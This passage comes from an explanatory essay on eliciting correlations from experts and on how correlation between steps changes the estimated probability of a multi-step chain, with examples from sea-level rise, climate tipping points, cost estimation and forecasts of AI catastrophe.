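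Experts can also contradict themselves when questions have several conditions. Suppose an expert says a quantity has an 80% chance of being above its median if a first cause is above its median. The interviewer then asks for the chance if a second, independent cause is also above its median. The expert's answers for the second cause being above and below its median must average 80%, so neither can be less than 60%. Software can calculate such limits during the interview and show them to the expert. Werner and colleagues note that this keeps the answers consistent but makes the questions less intuitive. If the analyst instead adjusts the answers afterwards, the expert may not agree with the result.

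### Which questions people answer well

Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some training in statistics. They judged the dependence between pairs such as height and weight, two companies' shares, and a share and a market index, and the researchers compared these judgments with real data.

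Asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate method, and it rarely led to contradictions. The verbal scale and the question about two cases from a population also did well. Conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the least consistent. Joint probabilities, such as the chance that both quantities are in their lowest 30%, were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. The students also found conditional and joint probabilities the hardest to judge.

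This was encouraging for Clemen and Reilly, who had admitted a year earlier that relying on experts to judge correlations "may appear to be a tall order". But most people have seen thousands of tall and short people, and an MBA student has probably seen plenty of share prices, while nobody has similar experience of how take-off speed and alignment difficulty go together. Other researchers have been much more sceptical of direct questions. Gokhale and Press concluded in 1982 that even trained statisticians would have trouble judging correlations, including from scatterplots.

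Werner and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested five techniques on male and female life expectancy, students' height and weight, and vehicle reliability. The best technique was to ask experts how the expected value of one quantity would change if the other turned out higher. The worst was to ask how much their uncertainty about one quantity would fall if they learned the other. It was the only technique that produced contradictory answers, and the answers often implied a zero or negative correlation when every real correlation was positive.

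Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles and colleagues reported a more realistic test in 2013. They gave 14 experts with statistical training a network relating sulphur dioxide emissions to fine particles in the air in Alabama. One group judged rank correlations directly, and the other gave conditional exceedance probabilities. The three most accurate experts had all judged correlations directly, but conditional exceedance probabilities did better on average across two versions of the network. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because the differences between the versions could have affected the results.

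Asking several experts seems to help more reliably than finding the perfect question. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Methods*, found that averaging correlation judgements from more experts or more methods can improve accuracy, though each addition helps less than the one before. Werner and colleagues add that averaging only the best performers' judgements reduced the error considerably.

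In practice, analysts don't follow the experiments closely. In the case studies that Werner and colleagues found, 61% of the models were Bayesian networks, for which experts mostly supplied conditional probabilities or verbal ratings. Analysts ask for conditional probabilities partly because a network can use them directly. Many of the case studies are poorly documented. More than a third don't explain how the analysts combined the experts' answers, and only 15% report using five to ten experts, the number that guides recommend for estimating single quantities.

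Software is another obstacle. One of the field's technical problems, according to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), is that some methods can only handle one quantity at a time.

### Scoring experts on dependence they can't look up

An analyst can test experts on pairs whose correlation the analyst knows but they don't. Morales-Nápoles and his co-author Daniel Worm proposed a score for this in 2013. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the expert's joint distribution matches the true one. For two quantities with a Gaussian copula, a true correlation c and an expert's answer e, the score is

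1 − √(1 − [(1 − c²) × (1 − e²)]^(1/4) / √(1 − ((c + e)/2)²))

If the true correlation is 0.5, the scores are as follows:

| Expert's answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 |

An expert who gets the direction of the relationship wrong still scores 0.63, while one who claims a perfect correlation scores 0. The score is therefore better for comparing experts than for deciding whether any is good enough. Analysts use it to weight the experts' answers and can exclude anyone below a chosen threshold.

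In a later study, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues asked experts about the link between extreme rainfall amounts and rainfall duration, and scored their answers against weather records. Weighting the experts by this score gave better results than any single expert. The experts who judged dependence best were not those who had done best on questions about single quantities. If that holds more widely, a good forecasting record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that someone can judge how the steps of a chain are related.

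### How dependence changed a forecast of sea-level rise

For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 glaciologists about the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. An ice sheet gains ice from snow (accumulation) and loses it through discharge into the sea and run-off of meltwater. At two-day workshops in Washington and near London in 2018, the experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each of these processes on each ice sheet.

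Nine quantities make 36 pairs, which was too many to ask about. The team kept 10 pairs that it judged important, plus three links between ice sheets, and assumed no other direct dependence. For each pair, the experts considered a world that by 2100 was 5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. They gave the chance that one quantity would be above its median if the other was above its own, and the same chance for the 95th percentiles.

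The experts' briefing explained why both questions were necessary. In normal conditions, two glaciers in different parts of Greenland may lose ice at unrelated rates because their local weather differs. But a huge loss from one would suggest large-scale warming, which would probably affect the other too. A Gaussian copula would have understated this link between extremes.

Experts could answer with a number or in words. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, translated all the answers into a verbal scale. Aspinall and Cooke had also worked on the original study. These are the scale's positive levels:

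| Answer | Chance at the median | Chance at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| strong positive | 80% | 80% |
| positive | 70% | 50% |
| weak positive | 60% | 30% |
| independent | 50% | 5% |

The gaps in the last column are large. Under a Gaussian copula, a 60% chance at the median corresponds to a chance of about 15% at the 95th percentile. An expert who thought 15% was right would have to choose between "independent", which means 5%, and "weak positive", which means 30%.

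The team built a separate joint distribution for each expert and then combined them, weighting the experts by their performance on 16 glaciology questions whose answers it could check. Only eight experts received any weight, and two of them received more than half of the total.

Kurowicka and colleagues later reanalysed the answers for 5 °C of warming with a more detailed model. This is the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100, before an adjustment for the ice they were already losing:

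| | If independent | With the experts' dependence |
|---|---|---|
| mean | 589 mm | 587 mm |
| median | 483 mm | 436 mm |
| 95th percentile | 1,484 mm | 1,654 mm |
| chance of more than 2 metres | 1% | 4.8% |

Dependence raised the 95th percentile by only 11%, but it made a rise of more than two metres almost five times as likely. That is a big difference for someone designing a flood barrier. The mean hardly changed, as expected for a sum.

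The effect of dependence on the 95th percentile was somewhat larger for 2300. Bamber and colleagues put that percentile at 966 cm, compared with 823 cm if the three ice sheets were independent. Adding the ice sheets' 95th percentiles would have given 1,208 cm, but this is correct only if the ice sheets are perfectly dependent. The experts had described the dependence only for 2100, and the team assumed it would be the same in 2300.

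In a pilot study for 3 °C of warming, the weighting of the experts affected the 95th percentile more than dependence did. With independence, the 95th percentile was 1,120 mm with equal weights and 719 mm with performance weights. Adding dependence at the medians raised the 719 mm to 749 mm, and adding dependence in the tails raised it to 785 mm.

Some answers were also hard or impossible to represent. One expert said that accumulation and run-off in Greenland were unrelated at their medians, but both were strongly related to discharge. By the check described earlier, these three answers would be only just possible if "strongly" meant 75% in both cases, and impossible at the 80% that the scale gives for "strong positive". Kurowicka and colleagues could raise the tail probability for run-off and discharge to only 47%, against a target of 70%.

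### How one climate tipping point affects another

In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) asked experts about yes-or-no events, which makes their study closer to a probability chain. The events were shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation (a system of ocean currents), melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

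Fifty-two experts completed a computer questionnaire in 2005 and 2006, and 43 of them gave a lowest and a highest probability that each event would be triggered under low, medium and high warming up to 2200. Fixing the amount of warming removed the most obvious shared factor. Otherwise, learning that Greenland's ice was going to melt would have suggested severe warming and made the other events look more likely too.

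The researchers then asked whether knowing that one event had been triggered would change each expert's probability for another, and in which direction. For example, if one ice sheet melts, the higher sea level might destabilise the other. Experts who saw an effect gave the lowest and highest factors by which the probability would change.

Five events make 20 ordered pairs. The order matters because the effect of Greenland on the Amazon can differ from that of the Amazon on Greenland. For 12 of the pairs, most of the experts who answered saw some effect. In seven of those 12, the majority thought the first event would make the second more likely.

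Kriegler and colleagues combined all this into a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events:

| Warming since 2000 | Experts weighted equally | Each expert's weight anywhere from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2 to 4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The upper bounds were close to 100% in all but one case, so they were of little use.

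An expert's judgement about dependence can raise the lower bound on the chance that at least one of two events happens. Suppose each event has a probability of 30%. With no information about dependence, the chance of at least one could be as low as 30%. If an expert says that the first event would at most double the probability of the second, the chance of both is at most 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. The chance of at least one is then no lower than 30% + 30% − 18% = 42%.

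Asking for a factor can produce impossible probabilities, though. Tripling a probability of 10% gives 30%, but tripling 60% would give 180%. The researchers asked for one range of factors to cover every level of warming, although the probabilities differed greatly between levels. They could have avoided impossible results by asking how much the odds would change, because tripling the odds of an event with a 60% probability raises that probability to 82%.

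It is also unclear what the answers mean. The question was about *knowing* that an event had been triggered, but Kriegler and colleagues write that they asked about causes and effects, not correlations. An expert who learns that Greenland's ice sheet has passed its tipping point after modest warming might conclude that scientists have underestimated how easily ice sheets collapse, and so raise their probability for West Antarctica even if neither ice sheet affects the other. A probability chain has to include this kind of evidence as well as direct effects.

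Lam and Majszak (2022) found that papers on tipping points very often rely on one of a few expert surveys, including the one by Kriegler and colleagues. Kriegler and colleagues included a link in their diagram if as few as four experts supported it, provided that they outnumbered those who saw no effect, and later papers that reuse such a link add no evidence for it.

A modeller can at least vary the strength of uncertain links. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* does this for four of the five events, leaving out El Niño. It describes 11,000 combinations of parameters for each path of future temperatures, varying the thresholds, timescales, and strength and direction of interactions. The estimated risk is the share of runs in which at least one event occurs.

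### Asking fewer questions

Asking about every pair takes 15 questions for six quantities and 190 for 20, and asking about the tails as well doubles the number. The ice-sheet experts spent six to eight hours answering the questions, even after the team had dropped most of the pairs. Werner and colleagues distinguish the number of questions from their difficulty. An expert may be able to answer 50 simple questions but struggle with one that has four conditions. This burden is part of SaferAI's concern about badly estimated copula parameters.

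Asking about a total can reduce the number of questions. In the earlier example, six gaps in AI capability each take 8 months on average, with a standard deviation of 3 months. If an expert's 80% interval for the total is 33 to 63 months, the standard deviation of the total is about 11.7 months. Solving the earlier formula for the spread of a sum gives an average correlation of about 0.3. That one interval replaces 15 questions about pairs, but it can't show which gaps are most closely related.

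If a single factor, such as the general pace of AI research, links all the gaps, analysts can also ask how much knowing that factor would narrow the expert's range for each gap. For six gaps, this takes six questions, compared with 15 if they ask about every pair. Lifland's 80% interval for handling large codebases was 0.5 to 18 months. With a score correlation of 0.7, the shared factor accounts for 70% of the variance in each score, so learning that the factor was at its average level should narrow that interval to about 1.1 to 8 months. An expert who thinks the interval would hardly shrink should use a much lower correlation.

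For extreme outcomes, Werner and colleagues describe a method that Philipp Arbenz and Davide Canestraro developed for insurance. The expert lists what could make the first quantity extreme, says how likely each cause is if that happens, and then says how likely each cause is to make the second quantity extreme too. Suppose large codebases take more than 18 months. With invented numbers, an expert might think there is a 60% chance that the reason is a general slowdown in AI and a 40% chance that it is a problem specific to codebases. If the chance that working without feedback takes more than 45 months is 50% in the first case and 10% in the second, the answer is

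0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%

The 0.7 correlation implied 47%. The actuaries who tried this method found it easy, but it assumes that the list is complete and that, once the cause is known, the exact length of the first delay doesn't matter.

Some experimental evidence supports asking about causes one at a time. In a 2004 experiment by Adam Zagorecki and Marek Druzdzel, people used a simulation to learn how three causes affected whether an imaginary rock showed anti-gravity, then described what they had learned in several ways. They were most accurate when they gave the effect of each cause with the other known causes absent, and least accurate when they filled in the conditional probabilities directly. Those single-cause answers are the inputs to noisy-OR, so the advantage might disappear if the causes strongly reinforced one another.

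### Conditional forecasts and language models

Forecasters can test judgements about dependence by making pairs of conditional forecasts about AI. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that AI fully automates AI research by 2030 if it fully automates coding by 2028, and the chance if it doesn't. The difference between the two estimates shows how strongly the forecaster thinks the milestones are linked. But only one of the two conditions will come true, so nobody can check the other forecast. A fair test needs many pairs, preferably about developments that don't all depend on the same trend.

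The last steps of a catastrophe chain are almost impossible to test this way. Carlsmith's figures give a 5.4% chance that the first five steps all happen. His 95% for the sixth step could be tested only if they did, and by then nearly all of humanity would have lost power for good. People can be tested on earlier milestones, but that may not show who is good at judging the later steps.

Language models could answer hundreds of questions about pairs of quantities, which would tire a human expert. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) presents a way to get a whole distribution over possible correlations between two variables from a model that hasn't seen any of the data. The method uses the model's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text. The paper's reason for using a model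 is that interviewing human experts is slow and expensive.

*Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) infers correlations from an LLM's choices instead of asking for them directly. The researchers have the LLM make a series of comparisons between patients, fit a simple statistical model to its choices, and calculate the correlation that those choices imply. They repeat this for different groups of patients to look for relationships that might be causal.

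Both methods recover a language model's implicit estimates, which are useful only if they are accurate. The training data contain a great deal of evidence about real correlations between medical variables, but mainly people's arguments and guesses about the steps of an AI catastrophe. Averaging several models' answers might not help much, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

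## How much the total changes when correlation is added

In a chain of six steps, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 can multiply the total by five, or by more than a thousand. The calculations below use the Beta model, in which all the steps share one unknown probability. Unless stated otherwise, "correlation" means the correlation between yes-or-no events.

They all start from marginal probabilities, so they don't apply to properly conditional figures, such as Carlsmith's are meant to be.

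### Six steps at 0.5

| Event correlation | Total | Times the independent total | Chance of the sixth step once five have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 2.9 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 5.3 | 78% |
| 1/3 | 14.3% | 9.1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 14 | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 32 | 100% |

Few people have an intuition for whether 0.2 is a reasonable correlation. The probabilities it implies for each step, given that all earlier steps succeeded, are easier to judge. For the six steps, they are 0.50, 0.60, 0.67, 0.71, 0.75 and 0.78. A forecaster who accepts 0.2 is saying that five successes in a row would raise the chance of the sixth from 50% to 78%.

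The correlation between pairs determines the 0.60 for the second step, but not the conditional probabilities of later steps. If the only link is an obstacle that sometimes blocks every step, the conditional probabilities stay at 0.60 after the first step and the total is 3.9%. If the only link is a common cause that sometimes makes every step certain, they rise to 0.97 and the total is 17%.

### Why unlikely steps and long chains are so sensitive

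The same correlation has very different effects on likely and unlikely steps:

| Marginal of each of six steps | Total if independent | Total at correlation 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53% | 66% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | one in a million | 0.18% | 1,800 |

In the Beta model, each success moves the chance of the next step part of the way towards certainty. With correlation r, after k successes it has covered this share of the distance:

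k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At r = 0.2, one to five prior successes close 20%, 33%, 43%, 50% and 56% of the gap between a step's marginal probability and 1, regardless of the marginal. Because that gap is larger when the marginal is low, five successes raise a probability of 0.1 to 0.60, six times its starting value, but raise 0.9 only to 0.96.

If the correlation is very weak, a shortcut gives the proportional increase in the total for n steps with marginal p:

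n(n − 1)/2 × r × (1 − p)/p

The first term is the number of pairs of steps. For six steps at 0.5 and a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives an increase of 15 × 0.01 × 1, or 15%, which is almost exactly right. It underestimates increases above about 20%, but an increase that large already shows the analyst that the correlation matters.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of steps, and so does the effect. These totals are for steps at 0.5:

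| Steps | Total if independent | Total at correlation 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.8% | 39 |
| 20 | one in a million | 1.2% | 12,000 |

If the steps are independent and each has a 50% chance, every extra step halves the total. With correlation, adding an eleventh step cuts the total by only a seventh, because after ten successes the next is 86% likely. Even a correlation of 0.02, too small for anyone to detect by judgement, raises a six-step total by about a third and multiplies a twenty-step total by about 17. A forecaster who splits steps into finer ones for precision therefore makes the answer depend more on correlations too small to estimate.

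When insurers add up many policies, small correlations between individual policies can produce much larger correlations between the totals. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010) describe this effect in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence* and observe it in US flood claims. For example, if any two policies have a correlation of 0.01, the total claims from two separate groups of 100 similar policies have a correlation of about 0.5.

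### Outcomes that any one of several routes can cause

Suppose six routes could each lead to an outcome with a probability of 0.1. Adding the probabilities gives 60%, which is right only if no two routes can both work. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 47%. A correlation of 0.2 lowers it to 34%, and perfect correlation lowers it to 10%.

The outcome is avoided only if all six routes fail, and each fails with probability 0.9. These failures form a six-step chain, and a correlation of 0.2 raises the probability that all six occur from 53% to 66%. An average of 0.6 routes work with or without correlation, but correlated routes tend to work together, so there are fewer cases in which any route works. Positive dependence therefore raises the probability of an outcome that needs every step and lowers the probability of one that needs only a single route.

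Correlation bears on the dispute over whether AI catastrophe or survival requires many things to happen. In a simple example, six matters could each go well or badly, with a 50% chance of either. An optimist thinks catastrophe requires all six to go badly, while a pessimist thinks survival requires all six to go well. If the six are independent, the optimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 1.6% and the pessimist puts it at 98.4%. At a correlation of 0.2, their estimates are 8.3% and 91.7%, and at 0.5 they are 23% and 77%.

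Dependence brings the two closer together but doesn't show who is right. They agree about the worlds where everything goes well or everything goes badly, but disagree about all the worlds in between, which make up 97% of the probability under independence, 83% at a correlation of 0.2 and 55% at 0.5. A higher correlation reduces that share, but the two still have to argue about what happens when, for example, alignment goes badly and governments respond well.

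The truth may well have both structures, with several routes to catastrophe that each need several steps. Take three routes of three steps each, with every step at 0.5:

- If all nine steps are independent, the chance that at least one route is completed is 33%.
- If the steps within each route have a correlation of 0.2 but the routes are independent of each other, it is 49%.
- If all nine steps share one factor, with the same correlation of 0.2, it is 40%.

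In the last case, the factor makes each route more likely but also makes the routes overlap. An analyst who corrects for dependence within routes but not between them will overestimate the total.

### When the dependence is negative

Suppose a laboratory has six safeguards but only enough staff to run three properly, and it picks the three at random each month. A safeguard without staff fails, so each one fails half the time. The correlation between any two failures is −0.2, because when one safeguard lacks staff, each of the others is more likely to have them.

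If an accident has to get past three particular safeguards, all three are unstaffed 5% of the time, compared with 12.5% if the failures were independent. An accident that has to get past all six never happens. For six steps that each have a probability of 0.5, if the correlation is the same for every pair, it can range only from −0.2 to 1.

### Health risks and extinction risks

Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when to include correlations in environmental health calculations. Analysts in that field may multiply uncertain quantities such as a person's exposure and a chemical's potency. The paper used the standard formulas for how uncertainty in normal and lognormal variables carries through a calculation.

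Such a rule has to take into account how evenly the uncertainty is spread across the factors, because the effect of correlation in the lognormal formula depends on it. Suppose a risk is the product of five lognormal factors, each with a 95th percentile about 2.3 times its median. Compared with independence, a correlation of 0.3 between the logarithms of every pair doubles the average risk and multiplies its 95th percentile by 2.4, but leaves the median unchanged. If one factor were far more uncertain than the others, the same correlation would hardly matter, because that factor would account for almost all of the spread in the result.

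Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, gives an example with two lognormal quantities whose medians are 2 and 5. Their product is typically about 10, and the analyst wants to know how often it exceeds 14.

| Dependence | Chance that the product exceeds 14 |
|---|---|
| independent | 6.5% |
| correlation of 0.3, Gaussian copula | 8.7% |
| perfect positive | 13% |
| perfect negative | almost zero |
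| unknown | 0 to 25% |

The second and third rows follow from the lognormal formula, and Ferson likewise says that strong positive dependence could double the 6.5%. The 25% is surprising because it is nearly twice the highest value that any correlation gives with a Gaussian copula. As with sums, varying the correlation misses part of the range. Ferson and Burgman pointed this out for extinction risk in 1995.

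Extinction models combine survival and breeding rates that vary from year to year. If a harsh winter lowers all of these rates at once, the bad years are worse than a model with independent rates predicts, and a small population may not recover. In *Temporal correlations among demographic parameters are ubiquitous but highly variable across species*, Fay, Hamel and colleagues (2022) measured these correlations in 15 bird and mammal species, each followed for 19 to 55 years. The average correlation across species ranged from −0.02 to 0.36 depending on the pair of rates, and it was positive for 14 of the 16 pairs. Fay and colleagues conclude that ignoring these correlations could understate extinction risk in most species, and they cite a review in which more than 80% of the conservation studies ignored them.

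Individual correlations vary widely around the averages. The correlation between the survival of young animals and adults was 0.08 in southern fulmars and 0.77 in snow petrels, two Antarctic seabirds with similarly slow lives. In Savannah sparrows, the number of young that successful parents raised correlated at 0.37 with adult survival over the following year, but at −0.29 with survival over the year before. One likely reason for the negative correlation is that when many birds die, the survivors face less competition and breed better. 87% of the estimates for individual species were too uncertain to rule out zero. Decades of data on thousands of marked animals often weren't enough to establish even the sign of a correlation, so a forecaster with no data on AI catastrophes shouldn't expect to estimate one to the nearest 0.1.

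### Default correlations in government cost estimates

US agencies that estimate the cost of missiles and spacecraft have the same problem on a larger scale. An estimate with 100 cost elements has 4,950 pairs, and analysts seldom have evidence about most of them. They therefore often use a default correlation, and they have argued for more than twenty years about what it should be.

The total cost is a sum, so correlation mainly widens its range, as it did for sea-level rise. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, gives an example for airframe production in *Correlation between Cost Elements*. Adding a correlation of 0.9 between related elements moves the median cost from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion and raises the 80th percentile by $24 million, less than 1% of the total. The effect is much bigger in a five-element example from the *Joint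 Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook*, where a correlation of only 0.3 raises the standard deviation of the total by 46%, from 73.0 to 106.7.

The best-known default correlation is 0.2, which the cost analyst Steve Book recommended in 1999. Smart (2014) reports in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis* that Book chose it from a graph of how much an analyst underestimates the spread of the total by assuming independence. With 100 elements, the error is 78% if the true correlation is 0.2 and only rises to 90% if it is 1. The curve bends at around 0.2, so going from 0 to 0.2 fixes most of the problem. But the bend comes from the square root in the formula for a standard deviation, so it isn't evidence of how closely real costs move together.

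Smart, then at the US Missile Defense Agency, looked for the default that would produce the smallest average error if every true correlation from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The answer depends on how one measures the error:

| Measure of error in the total's standard deviation | Best default for a large number of elements |
|---|---|
| as a percentage of the true value | 0.25 |
| the same, leaving out true correlations below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 0.40 |
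| in dollars | 0.50 |
| as a percentage of the estimated value | 0.63 |

Smart recommended 0.63, reasoning that an analyst knows the estimate but not the truth. All four figures depend on the assumption that correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally plausible. The 0.50 is the midpoint of Smart's starting range.

Measured correlations are much lower. In a NASA and Air Force model of spacecraft costs, the average correlation was 0.21 for development and 0.17 for the first unit built. A second spacecraft model gave 0.16, and a study from 2000 found 0.2 to 0.4. Smart considers this evidence too thin to rely on because it covers only one kind of hardware. Smart adds that critics never accuse cost estimators of estimating too high. This second argument is weak because, if estimates are too low on average, a higher correlation doesn't raise the average. It only makes an overrun look less surprising.

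Official guidance ended up closer to the measured values. A 2007 Air Force handbook set the default correlation according to the number of elements, and the *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* (2013) replaced this with 0.3. The *Joint Handbook* tells analysts to measure the correlation already in their model before adding any. For example, two costs that depend on a missile's weight will rise and fall together without any added correlation. The same advice applies to a probability chain that already has a shared factor.

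Harris, McRitchie and Smart (2023), in *One Number to Correlate Them All*, defend using the same correlation for every pair of costs, partly because delays are common and raise all of a project's costs at once. The paper describes two of the SEER cost-estimating programs favorably, as their maker would. Those two use a default correlation of 0.6, while other SEER programs assume independence.

The SEER programs also produce correlation in an unusual way. At a setting of 60%, they give every element the same random percentile in 60% of the runs and sample the elements independently in the other 40%. For six steps at 0.5 with a correlation of 0.2, this method would give a total of 11.3%, compared with 8.3% in the Beta model. *On Modeling Correlated Random Variables in Risk Assessment* (1999) warns that the choice of algorithm can substantially change the result even when the correlation is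 the same.

### A plausible correlation for steps about AI

A default correlation borrowed from cost estimation would matter more in a probability chain, where it changes the total itself and not just the range around it. Defaults for costs also describe how amounts move together, which makes them closer to correlations between scores than between events. If we treat 0.2, 0.3 and 0.63 as score correlations, they correspond to event correlations of 0.13, 0.19 and 0.43 for steps that each have a probability of 0.5. The totals for six steps are then about 5.5%, 8% and 19%. Switching from Book's default to Smart's would more than triple the estimated risk of catastrophe.

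A better way to judge a correlation is to work out how much the shared factor would have to matter. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy and each step has a marginal of 0.5. The correlation then fixes the probability of each step in the two kinds of world:

| Event correlation | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.36 | 80% | 20% |
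| 0.5 | 85% | 15% |

A correlation of 0.5 for all six steps implies that each step, including whether powerful AI gets built at all, is nearly six times as likely in one kind of world as in the other. That is hard to believe for a list like Carlsmith's, because alignment difficulty should barely affect the first two steps.

In the earlier table of invented numbers for alignment difficulty, the alignment step is 8.5 times as likely in the hardest case as in the easiest, yet the correlations between steps 3, 4 and 5 are only 0.15 to 0.26. The total is still more than double the product of the marginals. Strong beliefs about a shared factor can therefore produce correlations that look moderate, and a forecaster who treats 0.2 as negligible has misjudged its effect.

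For a chain of distinct steps about AI, average correlations between 0 and about 0.3 seem a reasonable starting range. The measured averages for spacecraft costs and animal populations mostly fall in or near that range, but this is weak support because nothing connects those subjects to AI. Higher values need a specific reason, such as two steps that each involve copies of one model missing the same warning. Some pairs of steps should be negatively correlated, as when serious damage alarms governments and makes the next step less likely.

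### Reporting a total over a range of correlations

A forecaster who can't justify a single value for the correlation can report the total for several. For six steps at 0.5, that might be 1.6% if the steps are independent, 4.5% at a correlation of 0.1, 8.3% at 0.2 and 14.3% at 1/3. The forecaster should also state whether these are correlations between events or between scores, and which model produced the totals. At a correlation of 0.2, the choice of model alone can move the total from 3.9% to 17%. Varying the correlation from 0.1 to 1/3 within the Beta model gives a narrower range, from 4.5% to 14.3%.

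If correlations differ a lot between pairs of steps, varying a single correlation for the whole chain is a mistake, because raising it would also raise the correlation between steps that ought to be negatively related. It is better to name the shared factor, vary how much it affects each step, and report the resulting totals. This also shows what research on the factor could achieve. In medicine, *Variable Correlation Substantially Influences Uncertainty and Value of Information Estimation* (Groeneveld, Glick and Schwartz, 2004) found that correlations between a model's inputs substantially affect estimates of how much further research is worth.

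When a decision depends on the total, the most useful figure may be the correlation at which the decision changes. The precaution in the earlier example was worth buying if the total was above 10%. For six steps with a probability of 0.5 each, the total in the Beta model reaches 10% at a correlation of about 0.24. At that correlation, the sixth step is 81% likely after five successes. People who disagree about the correlation only need to decide whether 81% is too high or too low.
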